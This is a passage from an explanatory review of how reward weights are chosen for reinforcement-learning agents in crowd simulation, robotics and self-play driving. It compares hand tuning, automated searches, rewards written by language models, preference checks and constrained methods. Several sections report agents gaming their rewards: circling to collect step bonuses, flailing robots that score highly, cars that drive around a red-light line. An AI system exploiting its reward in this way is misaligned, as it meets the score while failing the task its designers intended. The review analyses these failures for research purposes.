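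One submitted reward gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.5 at every step without ever eating, even though the ranking looks sensible.

A rough calculation shows when the agent would leave the water. Suppose thirst always returns ten steps after the last drink, which is the average. If the food is three steps away, the agent walks for three steps at 0.5, eats for seven at 1 and walks back thirsty for three at −0.05. That makes 8.35 over 13 steps, or 0.64 per step, so the trip is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has time for only one step of eating. The trip earns 5.05 over 19 steps, or 0.27 per step, and the agent does better staying at the water. Booth and colleagues likewise found that this reward worked when food and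 water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

The participant who submitted it had warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. They made this mistake anyway because they had not done the arithmetic.

Designers can make the same mistake with navigation rewards, as in the audited driving reward, where small penalties for slowness added up to more than the crash penalty. To compare rewards properly, a designer has to write out a few complete trips and calculate the total reward for each.

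### Do these results apply beyond a small gridworld?

Booth and colleagues studied a single task with four adjustable numbers and no reward for location. A reward for crowd agents has more terms, so it can overfit in more ways. But the study's participants had only an hour, while a designer working on a crowd may have weeks.

The robot-arm study is a partial test in continuous space, because it trained the arm on the same two rewards with PPO and two other algorithms, SAC and TD3. The table shows how often the arm reached its goal without a collision.

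| Algorithm | Pillar size | Collision penalty only | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 cm | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| SAC | 3 cm | 99.2% | 85.5% |
| TD3 | 3 cm | 100.0% | 88.7% |
| PPO | 5.5 cm | 9.5% | 89.4% |
| SAC | 5.5 cm | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| TD3 | 5.5 cm | 5.1% | 85.5% |

With pillars the same size as in training, the proximity penalty did slightly better with PPO and worse with the other two algorithms. Those differences are uncertain, and the lower scores came mainly from a few training runs in which the agent never learned to reach the goal. With larger pillars, the proximity penalty did much better with all three algorithms.

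Selder and colleagues provide the best evidence that weights don't always need precise tuning. They trained more than 500 policies and found that many of the weights worked across wide ranges. In the button task without an effort penalty, every bonus weight they tested from 0.5 to 100 gave full success, although training took twice as long with 100 as with 8. Raising the distance weight above 1 also made little difference. The effort weight needed more careful tuning, since values above 10 stopped agents from completing the task under three of the four effort penalties.

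Even these wide ranges did not always carry over to another task. A bonus weight of 8 worked well for pressing buttons, but it made agents worse at following a moving target than weights of 1 or less did.

The arm had no other agents to avoid, and its two main reward terms were compatible, since moving closer to a button also helps the agent press it. In navigation, progress and collision avoidance often conflict, so the weights may have narrower working ranges than the arm's. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that putting too much weight on a term for respecting people's personal space lowered the robot's success rate.

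### When is tuning legitimate?

Knox and colleagues object to trial and error partly because a reward function is supposed to define the problem, and a designer who changes it until the agent does well is adjusting the problem to suit the solution. A team that tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on it also puts the rival at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues point out that the same bias affects studies that remove one part of a method to see whether that part helps. Performance may drop only because the designer tuned the reward with that part in place.

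Knox and colleagues accept tuning in two cases. The designer may tune a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution. The designer may also change the true reward if watching an agent changes their view of what the task requires, but only to reflect the new requirement. For example, a designer might notice that walkers reach their goals efficiently but cut between parents and children, and decide that this should count as a fault.

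The second case covers much of the work on animated crowds, where nobody can fully describe natural movement in advance. But almost any change to the weights can be said to reflect a better understanding of the task, even when it doesn't. Writing down the new requirement before changing the weights makes it easier to tell whether the change is justified.

Booth and colleagues suggest defining two reward functions, one that specifies the task and one that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge the resulting agents by the first.

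### A more careful procedure

A designer should choose the task metrics first and keep them fixed while tuning the weights. For a crowd, these might be arrival rate, collisions per trip and travel time. A single metric is not enough, because a motionless crowd can score well on collisions or energy use. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also record each sub-reward before weighting, such as the number of collisions, so that runs with different weights can be compared.

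Designers can rule out some weight settings before training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues recommend checking a reward on a simplified model, such as the lone walker they used for the speed weight. The indifference point provides a similar check for collision penalties.

The reward terms themselves may also be wrong, and no choice of weights can reward an agent for something that none of the terms measures. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tuned only the weights of reward functions that a language model had written for a racing game, which improved some agents but was not always sufficient.

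With the progress weight fixed at 1, the designer can then vary the other weights on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times a first guess. Equal steps would waste trials on high values, where each step changes the weight by a smaller proportion. If neighbouring settings produce very different behaviour, the designer can test values between them to find where it changes.

Searching in stages takes much less time than running the full grid. The following plan illustrates this for four weights, using the training times from the 2022 crowd study and assuming eight parallel runs.

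| Stage | Settings | Seeds per setting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse sweep of three ratios | 125 | 2 | 32–160 hours |
| Finer search around the best settings | 10 | 8 | 10–50 hours |
| Finalists with new seeds | 2 | 8 | 2–10 hours |

The stages take about two to nine days in total, compared with 26 to 130 days for all 625 settings. The main risk is that two seeds may be too few to identify a good setting in the first stage. The last stage takes little compute and is important because the winner of a large search usually owes its score partly to luck, so its first scores tend to overstate its performance, as the DDQN result did.

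The designer should also test agents trained with the shortlisted weights on layouts and crowd densities not used in tuning. If the designer changes the weights after seeing the results, those scenarios have become part of the tuning, and a fair test needs new ones. Training agents on the shortlisted weights with a second algorithm or discount factor shows whether the best weights' advantage depends on the original training setup.

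Designers can publish the settings that failed along with the one that worked. Selder and colleagues note that papers rarely report failed rewards, which leaves other designers to run into the same difficulties.

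## Can a program choose the weights better than a person?

A program can try far more weights than a person and score every trained agent the same way, but someone has to choose the score it maximises. Automated searches have often beaten hand-set weights on that score, though the winning agents do not always behave as the designer wanted.

### Training inside a search

An automated search runs two loops. The inner loop is ordinary training under fixed weights w. The outer loop picks w, waits for training to finish, measures the trained policy with a task metric M and uses the result to pick the next weights. It looks for the w that maximises

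M(policy trained with weights w)

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agent never receives M during training, so M can be as sparse as one number per trip. The outer loop can't use a policy gradient, because the only way to find out how a weight affects M is to train another agent.

A program that searches for reward weights must compare them using a score that does not itself depend on the weights. *Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces* (2025) searched for the weights that gave a drone the highest average reward. Doubling every weight would double that score even if the drone flew the same path. The drone still performed poorly after the search, although the paper does not test whether the scoring was the cause.

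An evolutionary search starts with random sets of weights, trains an agent with each, and draws new sets near the ones that scored best. CMA-ES, a widely used algorithm of this kind, samples each batch of weights from a bell-shaped distribution. After each batch, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best sets and stretches it in the directions that led to improvement. If good sets tend to combine a high progress weight with a high collision weight, later batches vary the two together.

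Bayesian optimisation also starts with random settings. It then fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the score of untried weights and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. One common rule is to try the setting with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty. If the surrogate predicts an arrival rate of 80%, give or take 2 points, for one setting and 75%, give or take 10, for another, the sums are 82 and 85. The program therefore trains an agent with the second setting, adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026), which trains spacecraft to approach a target, runs several thousand episodes for each of these steps.

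Some searches save time by stopping poor candidates early. DEHB, the method that Dierkes and colleagues used, trains many settings for a ninth of the full number of steps, trains the best of them for a third, and trains the best of those in full. Training 27 settings at the first stage, nine at the second and three at the third takes as many steps as nine full runs. DEHB can favour rewards that only speed up early learning, as can a person who relies on short runs.

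### A thousand robots in twelve days

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, used an evolutionary search to train a wheeled robot for two tasks, driving to a nearby goal and following a path through a building. The reward for driving to a goal had six terms: elapsed time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, distance from obstacles and arrival. The search scored each agent on this task only by how often it reached the goal, and scored path-following agents by the share of waypoints they reached.

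The first 100 agents had random reward weights, and CMA-ES used the results so far to choose the weights for later ones. A second search then kept the best reward weights and varied the sizes of the network's layers. Training 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, took 12 days. At about 12 hours per agent, the same work would take 500 days on one machine.

| Task | Test | Hand-tuned | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
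| Driving to a goal | Score in training | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Driving to a goal | Success in new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Following a path | Score in training | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Following a path | Success in new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

In driving to a goal, the robot tuned by the search had a large advantage in training that almost disappeared in new buildings. One possible reason is that Chiang and colleagues allowed more time in the tests, which would help a slow robot more than a fast one. The hand-tuned robot twirled as it drove, alternating between forward and reverse, and its sensor could not detect obstacles behind it. The robot tuned by the search drove smoothly forwards, although its score did not measure smoothness. The search also chose the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

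The weights are hard to interpret. For driving to a goal, the search set a penalty of 0.12 for a collision and 0.45 for each time step of 0.2 seconds, so the collision penalty was about a quarter of the penalty for one step of delay. For path following, the penalties were 34 and 0.035, a ratio of nearly 1,000. The search scores counted only arrivals or waypoints, so a collision lowered an agent's score only if it kept the robot from reaching its goal or a waypoint. A designer who also wants to prevent other collisions has to include them in the score.

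### Tuning the weights and the algorithm together

The best weights depend on the algorithm's settings. Dierkes and colleagues studied this in a simulated lunar lander trained with PPO. They paired each of three reward weights with each of three algorithm settings, including the discount factor and the learning rate, and tried 100 values of each. The best weight on distance to the landing pad changed strongly with these settings, while the best weight on tilting hardly changed. In some cases, a small change in a weight determined whether training succeeded.

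They then used DEHB to tune the weights alone, the algorithm's settings alone and both together. Each search used as many training steps as 133 full runs for PPO or 80 for SAC. To reduce the effect of luck, they repeated each search five times and retrained the best result from each with ten new seeds. The table shows median scores. Lower is better for the lander, which should land quickly, and higher is better for the other tasks. Ant and humanoid are walking robots that should cover as much distance as possible, and the wiping arm should clean a table.

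| What the program tuned | Lander (SAC) | Ant (PPO) | Humanoid (SAC) | Wiping arm (SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 208 | 6,785 | 3,273 | 101 |
| Reward weights | 175 | 6,706 | 5,284 | 108 |
| Algorithm settings | 194 | 8,111 | 4,881 | 132 |
| Both | 177 | 8,049 | 6,033 | 136 |
| Both, with weights drawn at random | 171 | 8,013 | 5,913 | 134 |

Tuning only the weights raised the humanoid's score by 61% but the wiping arm's by only 7%, and a designer would not know in advance which to expect on a new task. Tuning both gave the best result, or close to it, in every column. It took little extra time, and in most cases it matched the better of the two narrower searches after about a third of its budget.

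For the last row, DEHB chose the algorithm's settings but the program drew the weights at random. On these four tasks, random weights did better than DEHB's or came within about 2% of them. Random weights fell further behind in two other tests with PPO, where the lander took 262 steps instead of 234 and the humanoid covered 6% less distance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training many agents and comparing them on a sensible metric, which a designer can do without a sophisticated search algorithm.

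People still chose the range to search for each weight, which ran from zero to the next power of ten above the benchmark's default. A default of 1.25 gave a range of 0 to 10, and a default of 100 gave 0 to 1,000. Dierkes and colleagues reason that designers usually know roughly how important each term is but not the exact ratios. They spaced the weights evenly instead of logarithmically, so 90% of the values in a range of 0 to 1,000 were above 100.

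Dierkes and colleagues also tried a score that favours consistent agents, the average result minus its standard deviation across episodes. A policy that averages 88 with a standard deviation of 3 therefore scores higher than one that averages 90 with a standard deviation of 10. For the humanoid trained with SAC, the variation between episodes fell from 12% of the average to 1%, and the average rose slightly to 6,103. For the wiping arm, subtracting the standard deviation did not improve consistency.

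These budgets are realistic for many crowd simulations. At the training speeds of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 80 settings with eight seeds each would take three days to two and a half weeks on one machine.

A program can also adjust the weights during a single training run, without an outer loop. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) recalculates them while a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, so that its body tilt stays within a limit that the designer still has to set. The trained robot was about as fast as one trained for speed alone and almost never exceeded the limit.

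### Rewards written by a language model

Weight searches can only adjust the terms they start with, but a language model can also write new ones. In the usual procedure, the model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy with each function, scores the policies and sends the results back to the model, which revises the best reward for the next round.

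A language model can revise a reward much as a person would. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes three rounds of reward design for a team of robots that must keep formation on the way to a destination. The first reward led to poor obstacle avoidance. In the second round, the model put more emphasis on avoiding obstacles and added a penalty for approaching them, but gave too little emphasis to the formation. In the third, it raised the formation weight and rescaled the others.

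*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods of this kind on simulated robot tasks. The same language model wrote all the rewards, and five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, one for each of eight rewards in each of five rounds. A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines them, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, while the others had surprisingly similar results.

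The same study tested 30 design choices on nine tasks and found that only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the highest return during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

Many more elaborate ideas, including several of the researchers' own, made little or no consistent difference.

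Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers attribute this to most of the rewards being weighted sums, so that later revisions mainly adjust coefficients. As further evidence, they measured the distance between each round's best reward and the one supplied with the benchmark. A distance of 0 means that both rewards favour the same policies, while unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The revisions therefore did not converge on the benchmark's reward, but the distance doesn't show whether they changed the coefficients or the structure.

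### High scores for flailing robots

The benchmark's own reward was not always a good target. Two of the researchers rated how natural trained robots looked in video clips, without knowing which method had produced each one. In nine of the 67 clips of humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl, the robot earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote simple controllers by hand that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned a similar reward, so the flaw lay in the reward and not only in the policies that training found.

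The two raters work on the project, so their ratings are weak evidence about naturalness in general. They also agreed less about naturalness than about whether a robot had completed its task. But they were confident in all their ratings of the humanoids, and the handwritten controllers show the flaw without relying on fine judgements. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

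Some methods replace the benchmark score with a vision-language model that rates images of the robot. This model was least accurate on the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. The margins of error are wide, but if the pattern holds, the model's ratings are least reliable when the search has to choose between good and very good policies. Contact force is also hard to judge from images, so a model that rates only images could miss dangerous force on the patient.

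### When step bonuses drown the goal

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why rewards written by a language model in response to a single request often fail. Their main tasks take place on small grids, where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward added 0.02 for every step forwards. The agent walked in circles to collect this bonus and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. The original reward for finishing is at most 1, which the agent can match by taking 50 steps forwards, and finishing ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more bonuses. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common failure was a misunderstanding of the simulator, such as using the wrong number for an action.

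The repair method trains an agent with each new reward for 500 episodes and checks for warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model can revise the reward up to three times. The table shows success rates averaged over ten seeds, including those for rewards that people wrote and tuned.

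| Task | Original reward | One request | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8-by-8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava strip | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

No method did best on every task, and the original reward did best on the last two. The improvements over a single request don't prove that the warnings work, because the revision prompts also included a general list of mistakes to avoid. When Wang and colleagues gave the language model this list and detailed instructions from the start, revisions helped less consistently. They tested three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling the model about reward flooding before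 it writes anything may provide much of the benefit.

The warnings can also do harm. Simulated runners have no finish line, so their recorded success rate is always zero, even when their rewards are high. The program therefore reported a problem in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. A one-legged hopping robot scored 525 with this method, compared with 882 with the simulator's default reward over the same total number of episodes. A different check removed the false alarms but did not produce a reliable improvement.

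### Checking weights against a person's preferences

A designer who can't write down a task metric may still be able to say which of two trips is better. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), the agreement score from the two studies by Muslimani and colleagues, uses such comparisons to check a reward. For each pair of recorded trips, the program calculates both returns and notes whether the higher one belongs to the trip the person preferred. The coefficient is

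TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y those that only the person considers equal. If the reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs, disagrees on two and scores one as equal, TAC is 10/√(15 × 14), or 0.69. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

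The check takes almost no computation because it needs no new training. In the 2026 Lunar Lander study, practitioners who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower mental workload than those who did not, and their agents landed on the pad about three times as often (p = 0.042).

Because tuning by hand was still laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also developed a version that a program can maximise. It averages

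y × tanh[α(G₁ − G₂)]

over all pairs, where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person preferred the first trip and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the function responds to small differences. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the program can calculate which way to move each weight. If the preferred trip has fewer collisions, for example, that pair pushes the collision penalty up. When the returns are very far apart, tanh is almost flat, which limits the influence of a pair that the person labelled by mistake. In three standard control tasks, rewards learned this way performed as well as or better than those from the usual method of learning from preferences.

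A perfect coefficient guarantees agreement only on the recorded pairs. If none of the clips shows a walker pacing back and forth to avoid a speed penalty, the designer can't tell from the coefficient that the reward favours pacing. Muslimani and colleagues reduced this risk by recording agents trained with different rewards. A designer can reduce it further by adding clips of each newly trained agent and asking for more comparisons.

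### Letting viewers choose the crowd

Animated crowds are often meant to look natural to viewers, so it makes sense to ask viewers to judge them. *Learning Crowd Motion Dynamics with Crowds* (Talukdar, Zhang and Weiss, 2024) used viewers' votes and Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings for training. Their 2023 poster, *Learning to Simulate Crowds with Crowds*, describes the procedure. The reward has terms for approaching the goal, avoiding overlap with other walkers, steering smoothly and keeping a personal distance. Viewers watch pairs of videos and pick the more realistic one. The program infers the best settings from these choices and uses those settings to train the final policy.

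The inference uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each setting a hidden quality q. The probability that a viewer prefers A to B is

e^q(A) / (e^q(A) + e^q(B))

If A's quality is higher by 1, viewers choose it about 73% of the time, and if the two are equal, each gets half the votes. The model can therefore use votes from viewers who disagree, and nobody has to score a video on an absolute scale.

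Talukdar and colleagues report that viewers preferred the resulting crowds. The walkers in their poster accelerated less and kept further apart than those produced by the 2018 method of Lee and colleagues. But the new reward contains terms for both properties, and a separate procedure corrects the walkers' movements when it predicts a collision, so the comparison does not show how much the votes contributed. Viewers' votes also suit films and games better than robots, because a person watching from above may like a movement that would feel threatening up close.

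### Choosing the score

An automated search does much of the repetitive work of tuning and can find combinations of weights that a person would not try, but a person still has to decide what counts as good. In the crossing experiment of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a search scored by energy use and collisions would have picked the collision penalty of 20, at which most walkers stood still. A long search can also make reward overfitting worse, because it has more chances to find weights that suit only one scenario or one lucky random seed.

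If the designer cares about several metrics, the search needs a rule for combining them. Suppose one crowd has an arrival rate of 98% and 0.30 collisions per trip, and another has 90% and 0.05. If the score is the arrival rate minus c times the collisions per trip, the two crowds tie at c = 0.08/0.25 = 0.32. The designer has to decide whether avoiding one collision is worth more or less than about a third of an arrival.

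That number is also a weight, but it is much easier to set than a weight in the reward. It compares two outcomes that people can picture, and its meaning does not depend on the discount factor, the length of a time step or the learning algorithm. The designer can also choose it after training if the program records each metric separately, as *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* does for a racing agent's final place, time in collisions and time off the track. The designer can then change c and rank the agents again without more training. But a search that focused on one value of c will have trained few agents that suit a very different value.

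## Can the weights be left adjustable, or replaced?

A search over reward weights produces one fixed set, so a designer who later wants bolder or more cautious agents must retrain them. Some methods avoid this by leaving the weights adjustable after training. Others replace a weight with a limit, drop most of the reward terms, or treat the designer's weights as rough evidence instead of exact instructions.

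### One policy for many sets of weights

A weight-conditioned policy receives the reward weights as part of its observation. During training, the program draws weights at random, shows them to the agent and uses the same weights to calculate its reward. The network learns to maximise

E_w[ expected return of π(a | o, w) under the weights w ]

where E_w is the average over the weights drawn. After training, the designer changes the behaviour by changing the input.

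Panayiotou, Kyriakou and colleagues (2022) trained animated walkers this way in *CCP* (Configurable Crowd Profiles). Besides reaching goals and avoiding collisions, the walkers can form groups and stop at points of interest, such as museum exhibits. Each walker's profile consists of four weights.

| Event | Reward before weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 | Goal |
| Step towards the goal | +0.00075 | Goal |
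| Step not towards the goal | −0.00025 | Goal |
| Every step | −0.00015 | Goal |
| Collision with a walker | −0.01 | Collision |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.5 | Collision |
| Step in a group | +0.001 | Grouping |
| Step at a point of interest | +0.001 | Interaction |

The designer sets each weight with a slider from 0 to 1, which the program converts to the range used in training.

| Slider | Weight at 0 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 1 |
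|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| Collision | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Grouping | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Interaction | −5 | 0 | 5 |

With the grouping slider at 0, a walker loses reward for being in a group. The neutral setting is 0.375, so setting a slider to 0 does not switch a behaviour off.

The sliders cover a wide range of trade-offs. One collision with another walker cancels the progress reward from 13.3 × (collision weight / goal weight) steps, each lasting 0.04 seconds. That is about a second of walking when both sliders are in the middle, 0.15 seconds for the most reckless profile and 19 seconds for the most careful.

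Other settings stay fixed and limit what the sliders can do. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is only four seconds. Suppose a walker is in a lasting group, with the grouping slider at 1 and the goal slider at 0.5. Staying is worth about 0.46, and by the reward table the walker gains by leaving only if its goal is within about 4 metres. Raising the goal slider to 1 extends this distance to about 9 metres. With the grouping slider still at 1, no setting of the other sliders makes the walker leave for a goal 20 metres away.

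### Training and testing the sliders

Panayiotou and colleagues used a curriculum so that the policy would not have to learn every combination of weights at once. Training began with few walkers and obstacles and moved on to more complicated scenes. They first randomised the weights for one behaviour at a time, near the ends of their ranges, and later combined behaviours and used the full ranges. They kept each set of weights for several episodes to keep the policy from changing too quickly. Training took four days on one desktop computer.

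They then tested each slider at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, with the others at 0.5. In each of three layouts, 75 walkers shared the same profile. A higher goal weight made walkers faster and kept them further from each other and from points of interest. Higher grouping and interaction weights slowed them down and brought them closer together. A higher collision weight increased their distances, as expected. It also increased their speed, perhaps because walkers that kept apart spent less time in groups.

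The comparison measured speed, density and distances, but not collisions or arrivals, so it shows that the sliders change behaviour in sensible directions but not how many collisions moving one prevents.

Panayiotou and colleagues also tried slider values well outside the trained range. With values below 0, walkers kept further from groups and points of interest, and came closer to obstacles when the collision slider was low. Raising the grouping and interaction sliders above 1 had little further effect. These results show how the network extrapolates, not which behaviour would be best for those weights. For example, a collision slider below about −0.17 corresponds to a negative weight, which would reward collisions.

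The designer still has to choose the ranges before training, and Panayiotou and colleagues chose theirs through "experience and experimentation". That is still trial and error, but a range doesn't have to be chosen as precisely as a single value, because the designer can correct a poor setting without retraining as long as the range includes a good one.

### Traffic in which every driver has its own reward

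Randomised weights can also make the other agents more varied, which matters when a policy trains against copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to drive every vehicle in the Gigaflow simulator. Each agent drew its own weights for collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position and running red lights. It saw its own weights but not those of the others, so it had to cope with drivers whose intentions it did not know.

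An agent in Gigaflow gains 1 for each waypoint and loses α + 0.1v in a collision, where α is a random number between 0 and 3 and v is the speed in metres per second. A collision at 10 m/s therefore cancels the reward from one to four waypoints. Even the most reckless driver, with α = 0, loses 0.1v.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in under ten days. For a long safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision weight to its maximum for all 50 cars. The cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. But the test was easier than real traffic. Every car ran the same cautious policy, the simulator added no noise to the cars' movements, and each car's observations slightly overstated its size.

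To find out which settings affect driving most, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of values and grouped the resulting paths by similarity. The preferred position within the lane explained the most variation, followed by how close a car had to come to its waypoint. The collision weight was not among the top six, but it may still matter, since two cars can follow similar paths until the rare moment when one brakes too late.

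*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and counted collisions directly. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. If one car in a pair had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference. Making one robot more cautious may therefore help little if the agents around it are reckless.

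Cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so had a very low weight, but the rate stayed flat above a weight of 0.25. Moving the slider therefore has no visible effect on how often cars leave the road over most of its range.

Adjusting the weights cannot add a missing reward term or fix a faulty one. The Tartu cars had no penalty for passing a stop sign, and they usually stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. They had a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. The red-light weight was already at its maximum in these tests.

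Newer driving systems still use randomised weights. *TerraTransfer* (2026) draws new weights for each agent in every episode, and *TerraZero* (2026) can also switch individual reward terms off. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues call extensive reward engineering and randomisation brittle and labour-intensive. To rely on these less, they add a small amount of human driving data to keep agents from settling on conventions that people do not share.

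### Applying a weight while the crowd is moving

A weight-conditioned policy responds only to the reward terms it was trained with, whereas a planner can add new aims while the simulation is running, such as having a crowd avoid a new construction site.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Crowd Generation Through World-Model Planning*, first trained a model on videos of real pedestrians. One network proposes each walker's next movement, and another, the critic, scores how realistic an imagined future looks. At every step, the planner samples 16 possible movements for a walker, imagines the next four steps of the crowd for each, and gives each future the score

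J = V − λc

where V is the critic's score, c is the cost set by the user and λ is its weight. The planner samples again around the best quarter, and after four rounds it moves the walker. Since λ appears only in this formula, the user can change it at any moment without retraining.

For avoidance, c is the share of imagined walker steps that fall inside a forbidden zone. Compliance is the proportional reduction in time spent there, so 0 means no change and 1 means nobody enters. Raising the weight from 5 to 10 increased average compliance from 0.607 to 0.863, and raising it to 25 increased compliance to 0.985. Weights of 50 and 100 brought no further improvement.

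In three of the five test scenes, some walkers slowed or stopped near the zone at weights of 25 and above. Stopping avoids the zone penalty as well as a detour does, and a four-step planning horizon may be too short to capture the benefit of walking around. A designer who measured only compliance would miss this problem, as with the collision penalty in a crowded crossing.

For attraction, c is the average distance to a target, such as a fountain. A weight of 3 gave a compliance of 0.645 and raised the collision rate by 2.8 percentage points. A weight of 5 gave a compliance of 0.951 and raised the collision rate by 26.5 points. The two weights have different units, so a weight of 5 is weak for avoidance but very strong for attraction.

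The effect of the avoidance weight λ also depends on the size of the crowd. The cost is an average over all walkers, but each candidate movement changes the path of only one. Keeping one walker out of the zone therefore lowers the cost by at most 1/20 in a crowd of 20 and 1/40 in a crowd of 40, so doubling the crowd halves the effect of λ on each decision. When Lee, Shin and colleagues doubled the setting that controls how many walkers enter, compliance at a weight of 10 fell from 0.863 to 0.701. But halving the setting also lowered compliance slightly, to 0.821, so this explanation is incomplete. They ran only one trial per setting in these sweeps, so small differences are unreliable.

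The critic keeps the crowd realistic. Without it, compliance rose from 0.824 to 0.858 in a separate test, but the walkers scored worse on all eight measures of realism and accuracy. The user therefore still has to balance two terms, but can see the result within seconds instead of waiting for a training run.

### A limit instead of a weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states how much of something is acceptable, and the program finds the weight. The task is to maximise the return from progress while keeping the average number of collisions C at or below a limit d. A common method trains the agent on

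progress − λ × collisions

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. The following invented example has a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip and η = 10.

| Round | λ during training | Collisions per trip | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
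| 2 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.04 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.05 | 3.6 |

The final reward is an ordinary weighted sum with a collision weight of 3.6, which the designer didn't have to guess. If a change in the time step or the progress term calls for a different weight, the program will search for it. People who know nothing about the reward can also understand the limit "at most one collision in 20 trips".

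However, walkers can meet a limit on collisions without reaching their goals. If λ rises too far early in training, the crowd may stop moving. With no collisions, λ then falls by only η × d per round, so it falls more slowly under a stricter limit. With the numbers above, λ takes 33 rounds to fall from 20 to 3.7. With a limit of one collision in 1,000 trips, it takes 1,630 rounds, and by then the walkers may stay still even at the lower λ.

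In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) add a minimum success rate as another constraint, so an agent can't satisfy every requirement by doing nothing. They also rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward add up to 1, which keeps the total reward from growing as the multipliers rise. Each cost is 1 when the agent does something forbidden and 0 otherwise, so a limit sets how often the behaviour may occur. In simulated navigation tasks for video-game characters, their agents learned to reach goals while meeting several constraints at once, such as staying out of lava.

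The method can also fail to settle when two very different policies lie on either side of the limit. In the earlier example of crossing a crowd, rushing takes 10 seconds and causes 2 collisions, while waiting takes 16 seconds and causes 0.2. If the limit is an average of 1.2 collisions, the best solution is to rush on five crossings in nine, which takes 12.7 seconds on average. But λ will hover around 3.33, where the best policy switches between rushing and waiting, and training may alternate between the two. The designer could end up saving the rushing policy, which breaks the limit, or the waiting policy, which is slower than necessary.

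A limit is therefore easier to choose than a weight when the designer knows what is acceptable and the agent can achieve it. If nobody knows what is achievable, choosing a limit also takes trial and error. An impossible limit makes λ keep rising, and the designer learns only that some requirement must be relaxed. A designer without a particular collision rate in mind, as is common in animation, may find a slider more useful.

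### The case for fewer terms

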